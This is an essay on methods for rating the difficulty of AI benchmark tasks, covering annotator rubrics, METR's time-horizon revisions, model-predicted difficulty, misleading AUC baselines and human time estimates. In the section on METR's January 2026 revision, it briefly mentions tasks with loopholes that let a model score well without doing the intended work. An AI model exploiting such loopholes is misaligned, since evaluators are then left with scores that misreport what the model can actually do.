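A kappa of 0.8 is good evidence that people can apply the difficulty rubric consistently, although these two annotators were close collaborators. It isn't evidence that the labels are accurate, because raters who agree can share a bias. Two raters told to call every long specification hard would agree almost perfectly, whether or not long specifications are hard.

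Checking whether the labels are accurate requires comparing them with results. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 together succeeded in 25% of their attempts on basic specifications and 2% on each of the intermediate and advanced levels. The rubric therefore separated easy tasks from the rest. The results show no difference between intermediate and advanced tasks, though a real one would be hard to see with success rates this low. All the tasks also come from one field, so the kappa cannot show whether a rubric would put security puzzles and web development on the same scale.

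### Keeping the scale up to date

Ratings need maintenance, which is easier when one team is responsible for all of them. In its January 2026 revision, METR changed the human time estimates of 26 tasks, about one in six of the old tasks it kept. It also changed the definitions of 13 of those 26 tasks and removed another 15 tasks. The modified and removed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the intended work.

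METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models released since 2023, dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new task suite and random variation between runs, and gives no separate figure for the effect of the 26 revised times.

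Revising ratings to a common standard would be much harder if the ratings were the responsibility of dozens of task authors, some of whom had moved on to other work. But a central team using one scale repeats any error in that scale across its ratings, whereas some errors would cancel out if fifty authors misjudged their tasks in different ways. The team won't find such an error without new baselines, however carefully it maintains the ratings.

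### Traps and surface features

Critics of central rating say that outsiders overlook what makes a task hard in its own field. TLA+-Bench illustrates this. Its rubric covers the logical features of a specification, but 64% of the three models' failures involved names. In these cases, the model wrote a well-formed specification but used different names for its parts than the checking program's configuration did. When the researchers supplied the names, the success rate rose from 10% to 18.7%. Someone who had used the checker might have predicted this problem, but a central rater had no reason to look for it based on the rubric.

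The outside view is a partial answer, because records of past tasks include the effects of traps that nobody foresaw. If crashing tools and mismatched names made earlier tasks take twice as long as expected, the team will double its next estimate without identifying the cause. But it will also double the estimates for similar tasks that have no trap, which leaves their order unchanged. Reference class forecasting can therefore remove a bias from a set of estimates, but someone still has to notice which task has a trap.

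Critics also say that central raters judge by surface features such as length. In TLA+-Bench, specifications average 17 lines in the basic group and 209 in the advanced group, so a rater could probably guess many of the labels from length alone. Bisharat and colleagues tried replacing their labels with an automatic measure based on the specifications' features, and success fell from 22% to 4% as difficulty on that measure rose. Since the rubric uses the same kind of features, they treat this as a check on consistency rather than independent evidence about difficulty.

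It is reasonable to use a surface feature such as length if it predicts how long people take. A central team with baselines from several fields can test this and stop using length in fields where it fails. Without baselines, the team can't tell whether length is a good guide, and a specialist who knows, for example, that the usual recovery tool crashes on large files has better grounds for an estimate.

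## The case for letting models rate the tasks

Hiring a specialist for every field is expensive, and a central team without baselines may be guessing. A model can read every task in a suite within hours, whatever the field, and rate them all again if the team changes its instructions. The quality of the ratings depends heavily on how evaluators obtain them.

Asking a model how hard each task is costs the least. Evaluators can also train a statistical predictor on tasks of known difficulty and apply it to new ones. The predictor uses features of the text and how uncertain models are when they process it. The most expensive method is to have many models attempt each task and count how often they succeed, which measures empirical difficulty directly.

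### Asking a model to rank the tasks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a detailed procedure for asking models to rate task difficulty. They needed to rank tasks because they ask specialists how likely an attack becomes if a given task is the hardest one a model can solve. Most benchmarks lack data like Cybench's first solve times for ranking tasks.

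A language model produces three rankings. It first scores each task separately, say from 0 to 100, with examples of easy and hard tasks to anchor the scale. Next, it receives all the task descriptions at once and picks the easiest, then the easiest of those left, and so on. Finally, it repeats the process, picking the hardest each time. A benchmark of 40 tasks takes 40 scores and 39 picks in each direction, or 118 questions, which a model can answer easily but a person would find tedious.

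The researchers combine the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives each task points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. Suppose the model scores tasks A, B, C and D at 10, 45, 40 and 85. It picks them in the order A, B, C, D when choosing the easiest first, and B, D, C, A when choosing the hardest first. In each ranking, the task ranked easiest gets 1 point and the one ranked hardest gets 4.

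| Task | Points from scores | Points from easiest-first picks | Points from hardest-first picks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The final order is A, C, B, D. One ranking put B above D, but the other two outweigh it. The Borda count reduces noise in this way, but all three rankings come from the same model, and the count can't remove a bias they share.

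Specialists therefore rank the tasks by hand as a check. Murray and colleagues compare the specialists' ranking with the model's, using measures such as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and report high agreement. With only two rankings, W is 0.5 when they are unrelated, so a value near 0.5 is little evidence of agreement. But they define difficulty as the success rate across a representative sample of models, and specialists' opinions don't measure that. In Benton's study, experts' judgements of exam questions were often no more informative than one pupil's answers. Agreement with specialists is therefore a good reason to let a model rank tasks in their place, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct.

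*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project, Easy2Hard-Bench, which checked difficulty labels against people's judgements of which of two questions was harder. Labels calculated from test results matched those judgements better than GPT-4's direct ratings did. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one might do better.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

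Krsteski and Meyer tested whether a predictor can learn from tasks that agents have already attempted. Their 5,230 tasks come from 17 benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and several other fields, and each task has an empirical difficulty estimated using item response theory.

For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the description and writes out some reasoning about it. A much smaller model then processes that reasoning one token at a time, and the researchers record how uncertain it is about each next token. They measure this by *entropy*:

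H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 if it splits its probability equally between two tokens, and 2.3 if it splits it equally among ten. The hope is that harder tasks lead to less predictable reasoning. The full predictor uses five small models and also includes how much they disagree, facts about the benchmark, the structure of the description, and an embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning). A regression then estimates how these features relate to difficulty within each benchmark.

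Krsteski and Meyer ran two tests, one on new tasks from benchmarks the predictor had trained on and one on a benchmark it had never seen. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and empirical difficulty.

| Features used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
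| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Even the best of these correlations is modest. In a separate comparison of regression methods, the best method ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy also varied so much across unseen benchmarks that the predicted order was probably useless for some.

Letting models rate the tasks is attractive because it saves compute. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, 25 times fewer than running agents ten times on each. That comparison leaves out the runs that produced the training data. The method therefore suits a team that has already tested a suite and wants to add similar tasks, but it is much less useful to a team writing the first evaluation of its kind.

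Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using the predictor to find faulty tasks by looking for large gaps between predicted and observed difficulty. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Agents solved the first task only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had found that it left out necessary information. They solved the second 72% of the time, and the audit had discussed it as a case of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answer in training. As expected, the first task was harder than predicted and the second was easier. But the predictor rated both tasks as almost exactly average, so the gaps add almost no information beyond the success rates here.

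### How a predictor can score well without knowing anything about the tasks

Earlier results for coding tasks look much better, partly because they use a different measure. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for four coding benchmarks and evaluated it by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each attempt at a task gets a score equal to the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, possibly by a different agent on a different task, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

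If every task gets the same difficulty rating, difficulty cancels out of the comparison, and AUC becomes the probability that a randomly chosen success came from a more able agent than a randomly chosen failure. That probability is usually well above one half, because more able agents succeed more often.

Suppose a strong agent solves 8 of 10 tasks, a weak agent solves 2, and a predictor ranks all of the strong agent's attempts above the weak agent's. If we draw one success and one failure at random, the chance that the success is the strong agent's and the failure is the weak agent's is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both attempts come from the same agent in another 32% of draws, and these ties count half, adding 0.16. The predictor therefore has an AUC of 0.80 without using any information about the tasks.

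When Krsteski and Meyer tried this on their own data, a constant difficulty scored an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Even shuffling the difficulties at random gave 0.610, and the empirical difficulties reached only 0.937. An AUC of 0.8 on these data is therefore much less impressive than it sounds.

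Ge and colleagues reported a baseline, which is needed to interpret their figures. For every task, it predicts the agent's average success rate, which amounts to treating all tasks as equally difficult.

| Benchmark | Same difficulty for every task | Predicted difficulty | Empirical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
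| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictor closes about half the gap between having no information about the tasks and having their empirical difficulty, but on Terminal-Bench it closes less than a third. When Ge and colleagues left a benchmark out of the training data, their best predictor scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, against a baseline of 0.571, and 0.743 on GSO, against a baseline of 0.637. They recommend treating such predictions as "a coarse first estimate".

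Their work also shows a better way to ask a model about difficulty than requesting one overall rating. They had a model grade each task on 15 points, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy it is to check the result, then used a regression to weight the points. On the two unseen benchmarks, these grades worked better than embeddings.

Showing the model the reference solution, the tests and information about the code, as well as the task description, also raised AUC from 0.786 to 0.845 on SWE-bench Verified. The extra material made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench.

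### Running models and counting successes

Evaluators who can afford it can run the models instead of predicting difficulty. Sun and colleagues did this for 25 benchmarks. For the non-agent benchmarks, they chose 12 models of widely varying ability, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and ran each one up to 32 times on every question. For the agent benchmarks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models.

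One argument against measuring a task's difficulty by the share of models that fail it is that the share also depends on how capable those models are. A task that half of the best models fail is harder than one that half of the weakest models fail. Accounting for capability matters most when different models have attempted different tasks, as on many public leaderboards. If every model attempts every task, the one-parameter formula ranks tasks in the same order as their failure rates do.

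Running one agent on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues. Running twelve agents would therefore cost roughly $4,000 to $6,000. That is much more than asking a model for ratings, but METR's first suite took over 2,500 hours of skilled people's time for 169 tasks.

A team can also add new tasks without starting again. Sun and colleagues keep the models' abilities fixed, run the models on the new task and estimate only its difficulty. They used this method to fill gaps in benchmarks. A model rewrote existing questions and the researchers measured how hard the new versions were, repeating the process until a question was close to the desired difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected questions missed their targets by 0.005 on average. People still have to check that the new questions are sound.

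### Estimating human time

Calculating a time horizon requires an estimate of how many hours each task would take a person, and empirical difficulty is only a rough guide to this. When Krsteski and Meyer used empirical difficulty to predict human times for 1,676 tasks, the rank correlation was about 0.42. The alternative is to ask a model directly how long a person would take.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tests a model's time estimates against recorded working times. The researchers took 1,000 tickets, which are written requests for a fix or a new feature, from open-source software projects. Each ticket had a developer's time estimate and a record of how long the work took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description and had to answer with only a number, whereas the developers knew the code and how long similar jobs had taken.

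| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is fair for ordering the tasks by length, and impressive given how little information Claude had. The gap is much wider for the lengths themselves. The developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log time and Claude's for about 21% (the squares of the correlations in the last column).

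Claude also overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated that of long ones. Such errors would distort time horizons even if the average estimate were right. Suppose a model estimates one-hour tasks correctly, but its estimate only doubles each time the true length quadruples. A time horizon that grew from 1 hour to 16 would then seem to grow from 1 hour to 4, so AI progress, measured in doublings, would look half as fast as it was.

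Models may estimate difficulty much better when they have more information about the task. A staff member reports in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that a model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, with a log correlation of 0.83. The tasks came from transcripts of sessions with coding agents, which contain far more detail about a job than a ticket does. But the human figures were also estimates, made by METR's staff, and nobody timed the work.

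WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, relied entirely on models for its time estimates because its creator couldn't afford to time people. Four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. The models had detailed task descriptions and scored example programs, yet their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

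Before looking at these figures, the creator estimated times for three of the tasks. The estimates were about a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. This suggests that the models guess too high, especially for long tasks, which is the opposite of what Anthropic found for long tickets. But it isn't strong evidence, because the creator knows the tasks unusually well, and Hinds's experts underestimated how long other people would need.

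The disagreement affects a model's estimated horizon much more than the estimated growth rate. With the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML. The creator's estimates would reduce that to between 5 and 13 hours. But the doubling time would change only from 4.8 months to 5.7, because dividing every task length by the same number doesn't change the growth rate.

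### Models rating tasks for themselves

Evaluators who want to know which tasks a particular model will find hard could ask that model instead of running it on every task. Models are somewhat better than chance at predicting this. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave models exam questions in groups of four and asked them to rank the questions in each group by how hard they would find them. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

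Models' estimates of how often they will succeed are much too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do, although successive Claude models seemed to improve.

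Longer tasks are harder to predict. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The models estimated their chance of success before starting each task, when they could read the code but not run it. The AUCs of these estimates were 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are low, but differences in ability between agents can't inflate them, because each covers a single model. Gemini's average estimate was 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

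Evaluators could correct the overconfidence by lowering all the estimates, but that wouldn't improve the ranking of the tasks. Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

It may be better to ask models about effort than about success. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their work on 38 kinds of task. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as ratings of confidence. But the models gave most of these ratings after answering, which is too late to help someone choosing tasks.

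In a smaller test, the models could skip hard questions after thinking about them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer every question. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 35% right when it first considered its confidence and 39% when it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved under either condition.

### Whether labels based on model results are circular

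The main objection to empirical difficulty is that it uses models' results to grade models. If "hard" means that models fail, then the finding that models fail hard tasks is true by definition.

Labeling tasks as hard because a particular model failed them can make comparisons unfair as well as uninformative. Suppose two equally capable models each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and which ones they solve depends partly on luck. An evaluator labels the 50 tasks that the first model failed as hard. The first model now scores 0% on hard tasks, while the second has probably solved some of them and looks more capable. Using hundreds of models to set the labels reduces this problem because each model has little influence on them.

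A better solution is to calculate the difficulties from every model except the one being graded, then see how that model does. Its failures no longer help define difficulty, so its results can contradict the labels. Ge and colleagues held back some agents' results and tried to predict them. On SWE-bench Verified, a predictor that used only how often other agents had solved each task reached an AUC of 0.852. It had no information about the new agents' abilities, so its predictive power came entirely from differences between tasks. Sun and colleagues also repeated their analysis leaving out one model at a time, and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable difficulties.

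This answers the objection fairly well if the aim is to compare models. The objection also applies to predictors trained on model results, which inherit any flaws in the difficulty estimates they learned from. A rating that a model gives after reading a task isn't circular in this sense, but it is less accurate.

The labels are harder to defend as a measure of progress over time. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability of their agents to zero, so adding stronger agents and refitting would lower the estimated difficulty of unchanged tasks. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the scale to an earlier set of models.

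Errors that all the models share are a more serious problem. The new agents in Ge and colleagues' test combined models and software that had each appeared elsewhere in the data. Leaving a model out completely doesn't remove shared errors, because the other models may have trained on much of the same material, and a task whose solution they have all seen will still count as easy.

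## Difficulty for whom

A maintainer might estimate that a software task takes five minutes and a contractor might estimate an hour and a half, while models' results suggest that it is almost impossible. These can all be right, because the maintainer is judging the time for someone who knows the project, the contractor is judging the time for a skilled newcomer, and the results show how often models fail. METR found a task like this in 2025, when it compared its own staff with contractors and models.

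### METR's internal issues

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. The issues were real work for METR's staff, and the models had not seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two separate jobs, so the researchers split it into two tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, had outside contractors attempt the work, and ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 on each task at least five times. All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

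Maintainers scored the solutions as if reviewing a colleague's code. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it (add it to the project) unchanged, 0.75 if they had only minor quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The last three columns give each model's average score.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
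|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The gap ranges from 5 to 18 times and is widest for issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers took less than five minutes, a contractor took more than an hour and a half, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts.

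The contractor's time makes those failures much less surprising. o1 then had a time horizon of 39 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope for its task suite at about 0.6 per doubling of task length. With that slope, METR's formula gives o1 an 86% chance of success on a 5-minute task and a 32% chance on a 93-minute one.

The likely reason is that contractors and models both start without knowing the project. A maintainer's five minutes don't include the months spent learning where everything is. But contractors often didn't know the tools and methods, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data pipelines), whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore become a worse guide to how hard a task is for models as they get better at reading large codebases,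 or if users give them a project's history and documentation.

This is very little evidence, because there are only four contractor times and one is for a slightly different version of the task. Only two of the contractors' solutions got full marks. The solution for issue 8 wasn't good enough to merge, so the contractor's 113 minutes is probably too short for that task. The three models' average score falls from 0.62 to 0.56, 0.01 and 0 as the contractor's time rises, whereas three of these four tasks took maintainers the same five minutes. But four tasks would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The fit is also loose, since o1 averaged 0.875 on a task that took a contractor twice as long as o1's horizon.

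Thirty failures on one task are not 30 separate pieces of evidence either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model attempts one of METR's tasks several times, the results are all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases.

Maintainers were better than contractors at judging finished work. When several people graded the same solutions, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91% with each other, and the contractors' at only 50–60%. Maintainers also graded faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution compared with 8 for contractors. Their high agreement could partly reflect preferences that only people on the project share, but it is a good reason to let maintainers decide what counts as success, even if their own times on the tasks are a poor guide to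 how models will do.

Maintainers' times are still the right measure for some purposes. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model saves money only if running it and checking its work costs less than paying a maintainer to do the job. At 3.5 minutes per review, checking two failed attempts at issue 11 would take a maintainer longer than writing the comments.

### The time labels in SWE-bench Verified

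The time labels in SWE-bench Verified estimate how long a fix would take someone between a maintainer and a newcomer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that 93 developers with Python experience checked 1,699 issues from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each one, and estimated how long each fix would take. OpenAI kept 500 issues that had clear descriptions and fair tests.

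OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked them to imagine an experienced engineer who "had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". The estimate covers understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code, but not those first few hours. Annotators chose from four categories:

| Label | Example in the instructions | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 196 |
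| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 42 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that needs a lot of research | 3 |

Kwa and colleagues say these labels are meant to represent a maintainer's time, but a few hours of preparation is much less than a maintainer has. OpenAI also warns that the estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution, and that a typical engineer would not solve every issue.

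The annotators, meanwhile, had to open the real fix before starting and study it along with its tests, then imagine an engineer who had seen neither. This could lead them to make the same mistake experts make when predicting how long novices will take. The size of the fix may also have influenced them. The average fix changes 5 lines of code in the shortest category, 14 in the next and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour category, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025).

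METR had its contractors attempt six of these tasks. Four were labelled "under 15 minutes" and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. That is more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had used to represent the label. Some of that gap comes from converting the label to a single figure, but three of the four tasks also took longer than 15 minutes. The two tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours took the contractors an average of 132 minutes, close to METR's figure of 120.

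If newcomers need a fairly fixed amount of time to find their way around, the relative gap should be widest for short tasks. Suppose it takes them half an hour. A 5-minute fix then takes them 35 minutes, seven times as long, while a 2-hour fix takes two and a half hours, 1.25 times as long. A single correction factor therefore can't convert one group's times into the other's.

This matters for time horizons because weaker models mostly succeed on the easy tasks, where the labels are furthest from the contractors' times. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Progress therefore looked faster on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest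 that the labels may be a reason for the difference.

Brand and Denain object that METR timed only about 1% of the benchmark and didn't say how well the contractors knew the repositories. If the contractors were newcomers, the annotators may have been right about how long engineers with a few hours' preparation would take. But the annotators had seen the fixes, so they may have underestimated those times. Timing people who had spent a few hours with each codebase would help distinguish these explanations.

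### How closely human time tracks model difficulty

Even a perfectly measured human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They used item response theory, with human time as one of the things that explains a task's difficulty:

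P(success) = σ( a − b × d ), where d = f(log t) + the task's own deviation

Here a is the model's ability, b is a slope shared by all models, d is the task's difficulty, and t is the human time. The function f converts human time into the expected difficulty of a task of that length. METR's approach makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated its shape from the data. Tasks in the same family, such as several versions of one puzzle, could also share part of their deviation from the expected difficulty.

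The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is therefore barely harder for models than a 5-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The two methods gave almost the same results for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

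They don't establish why the curve is flat, but the way METR timed people may partly explain it. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That makes a task longer for people without making it much harder for a model. METR also timed different kinds of people on short and long tasks. Its own employees did the tasks under a minute, using a tool that left out the general instructions, while outside contractors did most of the longer ones.

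This means some disagreements about human time hardly matter when choosing a rater. Raters who say 5 minutes and 20 minutes are predicting nearly the same difficulty for models, unlike raters who say 2 hours and 8 hours.

Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can also differ widely in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

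The time a task takes people is more closely related to its difficulty for models in some fields than in others. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), three experts agreed closely about how long search and coding tasks take people, and agents of all four sizes tested succeeded steadily less often as that time increased. *BRIDGE* (2026) found that human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty inferred from models' results. It used the same relationship to predict first solve times on Cybench, but those predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation.

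The match is weaker for computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared how long tasks take a skilled user with the average score of five models, and called a task hard for models if that average was below 0.3.

| Time for a skilled user | Share of tasks that were hard for models |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Longer tasks were harder for models too, but nearly half of the short ones were also hard for them. The researchers attribute this to having to see what is on a screen and interact with it, which people do with little effort.

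Outside software, the link between how long a task takes people and how well models do it can almost disappear. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. METR suggests that a longer video doesn't require more reasoning steps, because a question may depend on only a few moments. Nguyen and Fithian cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that human time predicts success poorly across a broad range of jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study AI performance on workplace tasks.

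Other stand-ins for effort can fail even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, a job's price did not correlate significantly with whether o1 could do it. METR says it still doesn't know why.

### When the label counts reasoning steps

A difficulty label need not involve human time. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. Questions are labelled easy if they require finding one piece of information, medium if they combine several clauses or need a calculation, and hard if they span several documents or need complex arithmetic.

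Pall tested twelve models and found that accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 83.1% on easy questions to 68.8% on hard ones. Pall concludes that the problem lies in the labels rather than in any particular model.

The result is partly noise. There are only 64 hard questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score 75% or 85% on them by luck. All twelve models also answered the same 143 of the 406 questions correctly, which leaves less room for the categories to differ. The scoring was also strict about the form of an answer. When another model judged the substance instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 76% to 95%, so even the clearest case in favour of the labels may be partly due to formatting.

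But the models largely had trouble with the same types of question. They averaged 67% on numerical reasoning and 84% on interpreting rules. A person without a financial background, who answered 60 of the medium and hard questions, also did worst on the numerical ones. The type of question was therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of steps, for the models and probably for people too.

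Benchmark designers often deal with this by checking their own judgement against models. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote coding tasks for projects they knew well, following a brief that explained what should make a task difficult. They then had to run each task five times against Claude Opus 5, and the team selected the final 100 tasks for being hard for current models. On 80 of these, none of seven models got full marks in all five runs. But testing against other models might have led to a different selection. Even among METR's earlier models, the average correlation between two models in which tasks they could complete was 0.73.

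### What naming the person settles

If an evaluator asks how long a skilled newcomer would take to write a fix that the maintainers would merge, the figures of 5 and 93 minutes for issue 11 no longer conflict, because the maintainer's figure measures something else.

The question should also specify the person's skill and what counts as working time. In its January note, METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) likewise warns that fitted horizons depend on the choice of human baseline.

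Raters who agree on whose time they are estimating can still misjudge how long that person needs. OpenAI's annotators all answered the same question, yet tasks they put in one category took contractors from 8 to 84 minutes. Some of that spread is ordinary variation between people, and some may be labeling error. Maintainers also remain prone to the curse of knowledge.

Specifying whose time is being estimated also doesn't make human time a measure of difficulty for models. An estimate of how long a skilled user takes on a computer task can be accurate and still give little warning that models will fail because they misread the screen. To predict models' results, raters need to know which models the question is about, what information and tools those models will have, and how strict the scoring is.

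People may also disagree about whose time should measure difficulty, and more accurate estimates won't resolve that. A company deciding whether to give its bug fixes to a model should compare the model's cost with the cost of its own maintainers' time. METR wants a scale that helps predict what models can do in unfamiliar projects, so it describes its two-hour tasks as ones a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

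## How far estimates miss measured times

Once evaluators have decided whose time they want to know, they can check an estimate by recording it and then timing that kind of person on the task. METR can do this for part of its suite because its researchers estimated the length of some tasks before baseliners completed them.

### METR's check of its own estimates

In March 2026, METR compared those early estimates with the baseliners' times. Based on this comparison, it judges that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of about 4 of the task's true length.

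A single baseline is also inexact. For tasks that several people had completed, METR treated the geometric mean of their times as the true length, and about 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of it. A researcher's estimate is therefore only moderately less accurate than timing one qualified person, mainly because qualified people differ so much in how long they take.

These factors come from standard deviations, which measure how widely errors are spread. METR works with the natural logarithms of the errors, where the standard deviation is 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for individual baselines. About 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the factors are:

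Estimate: e^(1.28 × 1.05) ≈ 3.8

One baseline: e^(1.28 × 0.78) ≈ 2.7

If a task really takes 4 hours, four out of five estimates should fall between about 1 and 15 hours, and four out of five baselines between about 1.5 and 11 hours.

The real gap may be smaller. METR used the baseline times as a "source of truth" for judging the estimates, but those times contain errors too. If METR didn't subtract them, 1.05 is too high. Suppose one person completed each task, and that person's error had nothing to do with the researcher's. The squares of the two standard deviations then add up, and the estimates' own standard deviation is

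√(1.05² − 0.78²) ≈ 0.70

which is slightly better than one baseline. The more baseliners completed each task, the smaller this correction would be.

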